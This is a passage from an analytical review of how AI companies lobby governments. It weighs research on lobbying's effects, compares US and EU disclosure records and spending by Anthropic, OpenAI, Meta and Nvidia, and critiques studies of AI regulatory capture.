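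The estimated return depends heavily on the model. Disclosure reports give an organisation's total lobbying spending but not how much went on each policy, so Kang had to infer the split by assuming that companies spend money on a policy only when they expect to profit from it. That assumption tends to make lobbying look profitable. The small effect on whether policies pass is probably more informative, although it comes from the same model.

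Opposition looks more effective than support. Kang estimates that a lone opponent spending \$3 million can cut an otherwise certain policy's chance of passing by about 1.2 percentage points, while a lone supporter spending the same amount can raise a hopeless policy's chance by only 0.05 points. However, the uncertainty range for the first estimate just includes zero, and the difference disappears when Kang uses another formula for how spending affects passage. Other research offers some support for the difference. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research on the American climate bill of 2009, which found that lobbying was significantly more effective when done by firms that expected to lose money. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that resources helped defenders of existing policy more reliably than challengers.

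Kang's study measured only whether policies passed. It takes the list of policies as given, so it misses any lobbying that changed a proposal's wording or stopped anyone from introducing it. In a shorter account, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, she leaves effects on content to future research and warns that a complete ban on lobbying might still change policy a good deal. The lack of evidence on content is a large gap for AI, because companies often try to change a bill's definitions and thresholds rather than defeat it.

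### What clients pay lobbyists for

The clearest causal evidence is about lobbyists' careers. Many lobbyists used to work for a member of Congress, and their high pay could reflect either their contacts or their ability. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by studying what happens when a senator leaves office. A lobbyist who once worked for that senator loses a powerful contact but keeps the same knowledge of policy and procedure.

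When a senator leaves office, the revenue of a lobbyist who used to work for that senator falls by 24%. The drop is immediate and long-lasting, and it is larger when the senator was more senior. In an earlier version of the work, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at about \$177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, with little recovery over at least three years. Revenue drops sharply just after the senator leaves, whereas it should fall gradually if the cause were weaker staff working for weaker politicians and their careers declining together.

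Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally donated to that politician's campaign. This measure misses many connections, since only 39% of the 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress had given money to the relative. They still found that lobbyists follow their politicians to new issues. If a member of Congress moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a connected lobbyist who used to work on health becomes more likely to work on defence. Expertise does not easily explain this, because a politician's change of committee is unlikely to make a lobbyist an expert on defence.

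Expertise does seem to matter somewhat. Politicians mostly deal with lobbyists from their own party, but the lobbyists they know from the other party are more often specialists. This fits the theory that lobbyists provide information, in which politicians benefit from hearing opposing sides. Lobbyists with connections and lobbyists who specialise both tend to earn more, but the premium for connections is more consistent. When Congress becomes more active on an issue, specialists in it don't earn more. Instead, lobbyists without a speciality start working on it.

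Both studies measured access and what clients will pay for it. Neither measured the passage, content or timing of legislation, so clients could be wasting their money. A premium for contacts also doesn't mean that lobbyists are buying votes. Bertrand and colleagues quote John Boehner, then a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, saying in 2006 that members could not tell honest lobbyists from dishonest ones without long-standing relationships. If he was right, contacts are valuable partly because they make information believable. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, add that a politician with little formal power can be a very useful contact if they can change the minds of people who have it.

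This research would be hard to repeat in Britain. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the British government did not require enough disclosure for such studies. The register it has introduced since then is too narrow to supply the missing information.

### The wording of rules

Congress often passes a broad law and lets a government agency fill in the details. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments and has to consider them before issuing the final rule. Because both versions are public, researchers can compare them to see how the content changed, which the studies of Congress mostly could not do.

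*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how comments from businesses and others influence agency rules. Early studies found little evidence that business comments carried special weight. With more data, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and several colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

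A more recent study by Love, which Tran and colleagues also describe, is less encouraging for commenters. Love analysed where agencies cited public comments in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of those citations, the agency did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments so they can show in court that they considered the objections, while keeping control of the policy.

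The two sets of findings are compatible. If agencies accepted 30% of requests from businesses and 15% of requests from everyone else, most requests would fail, but businesses would still succeed twice as often. Love's result is mainly a reason not to treat a citation as evidence of influence, since an agency may quote a company's comment in a final rule after rejecting its argument.

A change in a rule's text is better evidence of influence than a citation, but it isn't proof, because an agency may move towards the industry's position for fear of a lawsuit or because the White House wants it to. Tran and colleagues note that computational studies of large numbers of comments find, at best, weak links between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain. Unchanged text doesn't rule out influence either, since a company may have shaped the proposal in private before the agency published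 it, and these studies measured only content, from the proposal onwards.

Comments seem to work better when they contain something the agency can use. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, in which respondents valued data and technical recommendations. This supports the information theory, but the regulators' preference also favours organisations that can afford to produce data.

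*Shifting battlegrounds* (*Business & Society*, 2026) examined the arguments companies made while the EU was drafting its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The researchers used a freedom of information request to obtain every lobbying document from two consultations. They ran a structural topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together into themes and estimates how much of each document deals with each theme.

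In the first consultation, companies tried to influence what the law would include and exclude, and in the second they dealt with the more specific interests of other groups. The study measured the content of lobbying but not its effects, so it can't show whether the early arguments worked. Whether regulators then enforced the law firmly, especially in Ireland, is a separate question. The study suggests that research on AI laws should start before there is a well-developed draft, because if companies argue about scope first, research that starts later may miss the decision about whom the law should cover.

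### How much of this applies to AI

The advantage of defending existing policy probably applies to AI too, but whom it helps differs between the United States and the EU. In the United States, a developer that wants to prevent a general federal AI law is defending the status quo, while one that wants Congress to override state laws has the harder job of getting it to act. In the EU, the AI Act is now the existing policy, so companies that want to remove parts of it are the challengers. They might do better by asking for delays, but the evidence for that advantage comes from Congress, and the EU makes laws differently.

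Averages are much less useful when there are only a few companies. Kang could estimate very small effects because she had hundreds of policies, and Bertrand and colleagues had tens of thousands of lobbyists. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and few major laws. American state legislatures may eventually produce enough AI bills for a similar study, but the same companies would turn up in a large share of them. For now, researchers mostly have to reconstruct individual decisions. With so few companies, the industry's total spending is also a poor measure of pressure in one direction, since Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied for different things and some of their spending may cancel out.

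A very small average effect, such as the one Kang found, could also include a few large effects. Most of the 538 policies she studied never reached the floor of the House or the Senate, and lobbying could do little to change that. A major AI bill with the president's backing is unlike most of those policies. Kang warns against applying her numbers to other issues.

The biggest difference between AI and other industries is probably that so few outsiders have the relevant expertise. In Washington as a whole, clients pay more reliably for contacts than for specialist knowledge, perhaps because plenty of people can learn enough about a farm subsidy to lobby on it. Far fewer people know how a frontier model behaved in a company's internal tests. That knowledge could give AI developers more influence than other industries get from the same spending, and lobbyists' fees would reflect very little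 of that influence. The studies of lobbyists' pay can't settle this because they measured how specialised the lobbyists were, not what their clients knew.

AI is also changing faster than the industries in these studies. Two extra years under the old rules may not matter much for a power station that will run for forty. But if the five-month doubling time that Britain's AI Security Institute measured continued, the hacking and cyber-defence tasks that frontier models can reliably complete would be about 28 times as long after two years. Even if a company only delayed a safety rule by two years, it could train and release several generations of models before the rule applied.

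## What disclosure records show about money and access

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which supplies the data for most research on lobbying in Congress, also covers frontier AI developers. Every three months they must report how much they spent on lobbying the federal government, which issues they raised and which bodies they contacted. The reports show how hard the companies are trying to influence American policy, and roughly where, but contain almost nothing about whether they succeeded.

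### What the companies spend in Washington

The older technology companies still spend the most on lobbying, although their reports also cover many subjects that have little to do with AI. Meta spent \$26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI spend far less, but their budgets are growing much faster.

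The table compares each company's own report for the second quarter of 2026 with one from 2025. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), except for Anthropic's, which comes from Legis1, and OpenAI's, which comes from an earlier Axios report (2025). The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

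| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Some of the issues it listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | \$5.8m | \$5.99m | Child safety online, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | \$3.6m | \$3.57m | AI, privacy, content moderation, trade, copyright |
| Microsoft | \$2.0m | \$2.69m | Much the same range as Google |
| Anthropic | \$1.01m | \$1.97m | Export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards, military procurement |
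| Nvidia | \$1.9m | \$1.25m | Chip exports and the semiconductor trade |
| OpenAI | \$0.62m (second quarter) | \$1.2m | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

Spending figures for a single quarter can mislead. Microsoft and Google each spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Microsoft's total was about \$5 million, although its quarterly figures make it look as if its spending rose by a third. Over the same six months, Anthropic's spending nearly tripled from a year earlier, to \$3.53 million, and OpenAI's nearly doubled, to \$2.22 million.

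Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about \$7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Meta spent \$5.9 million, again the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

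These amounts are tiny for the companies involved, which could afford to spend many times more on lobbying. Nvidia had revenue of \$115.8 billion in its latest quarter, and Anthropic had \$16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses \$895.4 Billion in Commitments, \$16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The \$7.5 million is less than 6 cents for every \$1,000 those two companies took in, and the share would be even smaller if OpenAI's revenue were included.

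### What a filing leaves out

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter shows the kind of information American law makes public. It lists twelve numbered bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act on export controls, the KIDS Act on children's online safety and the Workforce Transparency Act. It also lists the annual defence bill, the federal budget and broader topics such as energy and "distillation" (training one model on another's output). Anthropic's seven lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

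The report doesn't give meeting dates, officials' names or Anthropic's position on any of the bills. The entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act reads "matters related to export controls and distillation", and a company could write the same line whether it wanted to pass the bill, block it or change one definition. Leaving out the company's position matters a good deal for chip exports, where the industry is split. Anthropic has publicly supported tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell more of them there.

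The disclosure records also don't show whether a company asked for a change in content or in timing. Anthropic describes its interest in most of the bills as "Provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which could refer to a safety duty or to the date the duty starts.

Axios found that the five biggest technology companies' lobbying reports in Washington list European technology policy among many other subjects. American officials can press the EU to soften its rules, for example in trade talks, so some lobbying over European rules takes place in Washington and doesn't appear in the EU's register.

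Lobbying through a trade association is harder to trace to one company, because the association files its own reports, which don't identify the member behind a particular campaign. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran \$10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a nearly \$10.5 million effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. That sum is more than twice what Nvidia itself reported for all of 2025. Teter worked partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could match only part of the CBS account to Nvidia's filings, although those filings do name chip bills.

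CBS's sources also said that Teter spoke several times a day to government officials, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. If so, that is remarkable access, but a quarterly report would list it only as "Commerce - Dept of". Nvidia got much of what it wanted. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and Congress had dropped limits on such sales from the defence bill. But President Trump may have wanted those sales for his own reasons, and lobbying reports cannot show whether he did.

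### Why the totals cannot be added together

Published lobbying totals for 2025 differ widely because they cover different, though overlapping, spending. The campaign group Issue One counted \$71 million for eight large companies, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record \$71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's \$109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives \$109 million for the technology industry. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that clients of all kinds paid outside lobbying firms almost \$130 million for AI-related work.

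Overlap occurs mainly because two organisations report the same money. Suppose a developer spends \$2 million on lobbying, including \$500,000 on an outside firm. The developer has to report the full \$2 million as an expense, and the firm reports \$500,000 as income. Adding the two gives \$2.5 million, although the developer spent only \$2 million. Bloomberg Government avoids this by leaving out companies' own reports, so its \$130 million omits the salaries of in-house lobbyists at Google, Meta and Microsoft.

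The \$130 million is also too high because Bloomberg Government counted all of the income on any lobbying report that contained one of its keywords. Lobbying firms don't have to divide their income by issue, so if a hospital chain paid a firm \$100,000 to lobby on six subjects and one of them mentioned AI, the whole \$100,000 went into the total. The keywords include "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses", so some of this work has nothing to do with frontier AI.

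Counts of the same companies' lobbying spending can differ too. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about \$6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, but the reports that Stan describes add up to \$4.4 million. For Anthropic alone in the third quarter of 2025, Legis1 gives \$1.01 million and Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives \$1.18 million. Perhaps the higher counts include payments to outside firms. Comparing spending over time is only safe with figures from the same count.

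A lobbying total can depend more on which companies are counted than on how many. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 companies and their trade associations spent \$20 million in the first quarter of 2026, though Fortune (2026) attributed the whole sum to the companies. Stan's total for the same quarter is higher, at about \$21 million, even though it covers only seven companies, because those seven include Amazon, Apple and Tesla.

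The \$130 million figure has faults, but it shows that frontier developers are a minority of those lobbying on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about \$3 million in 2025. Lobbying firms reported AI work for Disney, the Association of American Publishers and the Center for Humane Technology, a charity. The Recording Industry Association of America spent \$1.9 million on copyright, AI and other issues in the second quarter of 2025, three times as much as OpenAI. It lobbied on a bill that would make companies liable for unauthorised digital copies of people. Ball worries about this kind of pressure from older industries.

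Given this, the popular complaint that "all of the money" is against regulation and accountability, as Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO, seems exaggerated. AI companies certainly outspend safety charities, but record labels also have money, and POGO points out that some AI companies favour more oversight.

### Former officials on the payroll

American filings give more detail about individual lobbyists. A company must disclose the past government posts of each lobbyist it lists for the first time. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed three such lobbyists. One was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, after more than a decade with Senator Patty Murray. Another was a special assistant at the Defense Department until the same month, and then a deputy chief of staff in the House until January 2026.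 The third left the staff of the House Financial Services Committee in 2012.

All three lobbyists were still lobbying for Anthropic in the second quarter, but the fields for their former government posts are blank in that quarter's report because the lobbyists were no longer new. Someone who read only this latest filing could wrongly conclude that Anthropic employed no former officials.

Outside firms offer similar experience. OpenAI is a client of DLA Piper, whose head of AI policy was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. Richard Burr, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also works there. Google and Meta use a small firm whose founder advised Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee for seven years and later worked for Google. Issue One counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for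 every two members of Congress. It later counted 324 for the second quarter.

The research on lobbyists' pay found that clients value such contacts highly, so these hires are good evidence that the companies are seeking access. They are weaker evidence that the companies have influence. The former White House liaison knows how the Senate works as well as whom to call there, and the administration they served has left office. At least 30 of the 307 lobbyists worked for firms that represented two or more of the six companies, and those companies don't always agree.

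The EU's register does not record lobbyists' past jobs, so researchers have to use career histories to trace moves between government and industry. Aura Salla, for instance, worked at the European Commission, ran Meta's lobbying in Brussels from 2020 to 2023 and won a seat in the European Parliament in 2024. The EU bars former commissioners from lobbying the Commission for two years after they leave, and former Commission presidents for three. Less senior staff face weaker limits.

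### Budgets and meetings in Brussels

Digital companies and their associations spend €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up by a third from €113 million in 2023, according to a 2025 count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The count covers the whole digital industry, including telecoms companies and online shops, so the total doesn't measure spending on the AI Act. Organisations also estimate their own budgets and report them in bands, which makes small changes meaningless. A company whose spending rises from €1.24 million to €1.26 million may move up a band, while a larger rise within a band doesn't appear in the records.

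The EU's meeting records are more useful than its lobbying budget disclosures for following a particular law. Commissioners, their personal staff and the Commission's managers must publish the date, organisation and subject of their meetings with lobbyists, and members of the European Parliament must do the same. A researcher can see whether a developer met the official in charge of the AI Act in the weeks before a draft changed. No American filing would provide that information. The records also list charities, smaller firms and unions, so they can show whether access was unequal.

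Meeting counts are less informative than they look. In 2025 the Commission extended the duty to publish meetings from its most senior officials to all of its managers, so the number of recorded meetings would have risen that year even if lobbying had not changed. The counts also do not show who asked for each meeting. An official drafting a rule on model testing may have invited developers to explain how testing works. Junior officials, who often write the first draft, do not have to publish their meetings.

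### One meeting under six laws

How much the public learns from disclosure records depends heavily on the country, because the laws differ in who must register and what must be recorded.

| Place | Who must register | Spending | Individual meetings | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Lobbying firms, and companies with their own lobbyists, above a minimum amount | Every quarter | Not published | On request from agencies, but not from Congress |
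| European Union | Any organisation that wants to meet senior officials, including companies with in-house lobbyists | Every year, in bands | Published | Brief minutes of Commission meetings; the rest on request |
| United Kingdom | Only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients | Not published | Departments publish ministers' meetings separately | On request |
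| Canada | Consultants, and companies whose employees do a significant amount of lobbying | Not published | Published monthly | On request |
| Germany | Consultants and companies in regular contact with parliament or the federal government | Every year, in bands | Not published | Companies upload important position papers on specific laws |
| Ireland | Consultants, and companies with more than ten employees | Not published | Companies name the officials they contacted, three times a year | On request |

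Suppose that on 10 March the full-time policy director of an AI developer meets the minister responsible for AI. The director asks the government to postpone a new testing requirement by a year and leaves a two-page redraft of the clause.

In the United States, the company would file a report by 20 April listing its total lobbying costs for the quarter, the director's name, the bill and the department. The public would not learn that the meeting took place, whom she met or what she wanted. In the EU, she would meet a commissioner instead of a minister, and the date, the company and the subject would appear online within about two weeks, with short minutes. The minutes might not mention the request for a delay, depending on how the commissioner's staff wrote them.

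The British lobbying register would show nothing, because the director works for the company itself. Months later, the minister's department would list the meeting, perhaps described only as "to discuss AI regulation". Canada's register would show the minister, the date and the general subject by 15 April, but not the costs or a copy of the redraft.

Disclosure in Germany would be almost the reverse. The meeting would stay private, but the company would probably have to upload the redraft and state which ministry received it. The public could then compare the company's exact wording with the final law. Ireland asks lobbyists to state the result they were seeking, so the company's May return should show that it wanted a delay. The return would also include the minister's name, though not necessarily the date of the meeting.

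The German and Irish records are the most helpful for measuring how closely the final rules match a company's preferences, because they show what the company asked for. The Canadian and European records are better for reconstructing the order of events. None of them would show whether ministers had agreed on a delay before the meeting.

The laws also all tend to miss quick, informal contact. A text message to a minister's adviser can matter more than an hour-long meeting, but it is much less likely to appear in any of these records. Companies that lobby in several places can also look more active in the ones with better disclosure. A developer with identical lobbying teams in London and Ottawa would appear in monthly records in Canada but leave little record in Britain, apart from the meetings that departments chose to describe properly.

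### Could rising spending just mean more bills?

Spending may be rising simply because AI companies are growing and more bills affect them. Lobbyists and political experts gave the Financial Times a similar explanation, according to digi.no, saying that the industry faces more political fights and is building a permanent presence in Washington. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms from AI.

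Anthropic's filings support the explanation, since they suggest that the company spread a slightly larger budget over many more subjects. Its first-quarter report named three numbered bills and its second-quarter report named twelve, but its spending rose by only 26%, from \$1.56 million to \$1.97 million. Spending per bill therefore fell from about \$520,000 to \$164,000. This calculation is crude because much of the money went on agencies and general topics, and a more careful compliance officer could also produce a longer list.

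More bills can't be the whole explanation, though, because Google and Meta faced most of the same bills and did not increase their spending much. Stan reports that seven of the largest technology companies, including Nvidia, spent \$21.25 million in the second quarter, almost exactly as much as in the first. There was no general lobbying boom either, since some firms had record revenue in the third quarter while others' earnings fell, according to Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms*. Spending grew fastest at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had only small lobbying operations a few years ago. Anthropic spent \$210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying. It had to hire lobbyists to work on AI bills, while Google could use the dozens it already had.

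Revenue doesn't explain the pattern well either. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, yet the company reported less lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025. So the rise at the two developers looks mostly like newcomers catching up, which is a good reason not to treat a record quarter as evidence of growing influence. The new lobbyists may still be effective, because a company with seven lobbyists can work on bills that a company with one would have to ignore.

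Sometimes the government acts first and the lobbying follows. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take models offline and hurry into negotiations, according to Axios. Anthropic listed the department among the bodies it contacted in the second quarter, but not in the first. At least some of the second quarter's lobbying was therefore a response to the restrictions, the same confounding found in studies of Congress.

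## What experts, news coverage and public comments reveal

Lobbying disclosures rarely show what a company told an official, so researchers have interviewed people who work on AI policy, read news reports and Senate transcripts, and analysed the written comments that governments collect before making rules. These sources show much more clearly what companies argue and where they argue it. But readers can easily mistake a vivid account of how a company lobbies for evidence that the lobbying worked.

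### What people close to policymaking notice

An early study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, drew on 17 interviews about American AI policy, conducted in January and February 2024. Most interviewees worked at American think tanks, advocacy groups and universities. One was a congressional staffer, one was a former staffer, and four worked for European organisations. The researchers found them through expert lists, web searches and referrals rather than at random, and did not contact anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

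The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways companies might influence policy, asked for additions, and then asked which mattered most in AI at the time.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews that called it important |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Steering university research through money, jobs or computing power | 10 |
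| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only the favourable parts | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to executives and engineers because of their standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing how journalists cover AI | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

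The numbers measure how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Agenda-setting also had an advantage in this count because it is such a broad category. It covers warnings that regulation would give China the lead, workshops on which risks officials should worry about, and voluntary safety policies that companies hope will become the model for a law.

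The interviewees' stories are more useful than the counts. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have the advantage, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. The staffer also remembered a hearing where former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress some helpful information, mixed with points that suited the company. If someone who was there found the two mixed, a researcher with only a meeting record has little hope of separating them.

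Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the companies had. Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. Even the first condition is hard to apply, because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. Two experts could therefore disagree about whether the same light rule was capture or good policy.

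### What witnesses and senators took for granted

Senate hearing transcripts provide evidence of agenda-setting that doesn't depend on interviewees' memories. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped short passages by theme and identified three assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies' success would protect American values.

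The best example is how the two hearings described AI's benefits. At the first, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wanted to build tools that could one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Leach argues that such promises make the harms AI already causes seem worth accepting, which weakens the case for strict rules.

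It is much less clear that the senators got these ideas from the companies. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also says senators took up the argument about American values after industry witnesses had laid it out. But Chris Coons, the first senator quoted on the danger of Chinese AI, spoke at the first hearing, and the fullest industry version came from a chief executive at the fifth. The senators may have heard the argument earlier from other companies, or everyone may have picked it up from the same newspapers.

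Some of the optimism came from outside industry. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, \$14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. His example shows that a person can expect huge benefits and still want strict rules. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, but he compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds more like a complaint about missing rules than a defence of the companies.

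The witness list was also more varied than Leach suggests. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses and classifies only eight of them as purely from the technology industry. Three of the eight ran companies that appeared at a hearing on election deepfakes. Only Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei led companies whose main business was training frontier models, and senators gave most of the last hearing to former technology insiders. Leach does not report how often each assumption came up or was challenged. The study is good evidence that these ideas came up at the hearings, but weaker evidence that they dominated the discussion or that companies introduced them.

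### When every contact counts as capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the whole range of corporate tactics. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms" and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, though that number means less than it seems to.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that they had collected themselves, choosing ones that dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were from Reuters. A search for news about AI policy around three international AI summits gave 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained at least one word from a list that included "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" and "policy", which left 683. They judged 181 of those suitable from their titles and sampled 75.

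| | Researchers' own collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Capture mechanisms found | 79 | 170 |
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention officials moving to industry or back | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying was about thirteen times as common in the articles the researchers had collected themselves. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much lobbying goes on. Ordinary meetings between companies and officials are seldom news, so Reuters will miss most of them, while people who collect articles about capture will find a lot of lobbying. The title words probably mattered too, because a search for company names and "antitrust" will turn up many legal disputes.

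Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles, agreed on at least one label for another 44, and had no label in common for 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach when an article may contain several mechanisms, but having no label in common for about a third of the articles is a bad sign, especially when both readers belong to the team that wrote the definitions. The readers then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they still disagreed on. This would have corrected simple mistakes, such as a missed sentence, but it doesn't show that a different team would get a number close to 249.

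One disagreement relevant to location concerned an article that described Mistral's partnership with the German defence start-up Helsing as a way for Mistral to build closer ties with the German government. One reader labelled this economic coercion of government and the other did not. The team settled it by restricting the label to explicit threats, which makes the label easier to apply but leaves out implied threats to leave a country and most structural power.

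The larger problem is how much the list includes. Birhane and colleagues define lobbying as communication meant to influence a public official's decisions or create a favourable position, so a sensible reply to a consultation would count. They also include private meetings outside the channels that lobbying laws regulate, which would cover many routine meetings in Britain and perhaps Andy Burnham's publicly announced calls to Amodei and Demis Hassabis.

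The readers could choose "no capture" only if none of the 27 mechanisms applied. They had no label for a company that lobbied and lost, asked for a stricter rule, or persuaded an official with a good argument. A charity campaigning for stricter AI laws could easily be labelled with four mechanisms for lobbying legislators, meeting officials privately, funding research and running a press campaign. A list like this can't separate capture from policy engagement, because it records only what organisations do, not the resulting policy.

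Some of the mechanisms have little to do with making rules. Outside the category for shaping public debate, the most common group was "elusion of law", which includes breaking or misreading existing privacy, copyright and competition law. A company that copies books illegally, for example, breaks a rule without changing it. Lawbreaking can eventually change the law, and one expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought AI companies might copy Uber, which disrupted taxi regulation until cities had to legalise the company's service. But lawmakers have to respond for that to happen, and an article about the lawbreaking alone won't show that response.

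The same group includes "relocation of development and labour", which the researchers define as moving workers or operations from one place to another. Under a literal reading, a developer that moves some engineers from San Francisco to a new office in London has used a capture mechanism, regardless of its reasons or how the British government responds.

Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs and that their results do not show any effect on regulation. They are right, so it is odd that they also conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. Their list is more useful as a set of leads for journalists and researchers.

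The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. When the readers thought a government had adopted the industry's way of thinking, competitiveness was the argument that most often accompanied it. This fits what the interviewees said about agenda-setting, although a finance minister would care about competitiveness even without hearing about it from technology companies.

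### Who brings the evidence

Only one of the 17 interviews included an example of companies swamping officials with technical material, which Wendy Wagner calls information capture. In that mild example, many companies commented on a government framework for managing AI risks.

Tran and colleagues looked for evidence of information capture in a much larger set of documents. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. After they removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical copies and supplementary attachments, 2,664 comments remained. They then used a language model to find the sources each comment cited.

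Longer comments naturally cite more, so the researchers estimated how many citations each type of commenter would include at the same length:

$$\text{expected citations} = 4.01 \times R \times \left(\frac{w}{w_0}\right)^{1.261}$$

Here $w$ is the number of words in the comment, $w_0$ is a typical length, and $R$ compares the type of commenter with a business. At the typical length, the last term is 1 and the estimates are as follows.

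| Commenter | $R$ | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. This suggests that companies were not trying to overwhelm regulators with scientific literature.

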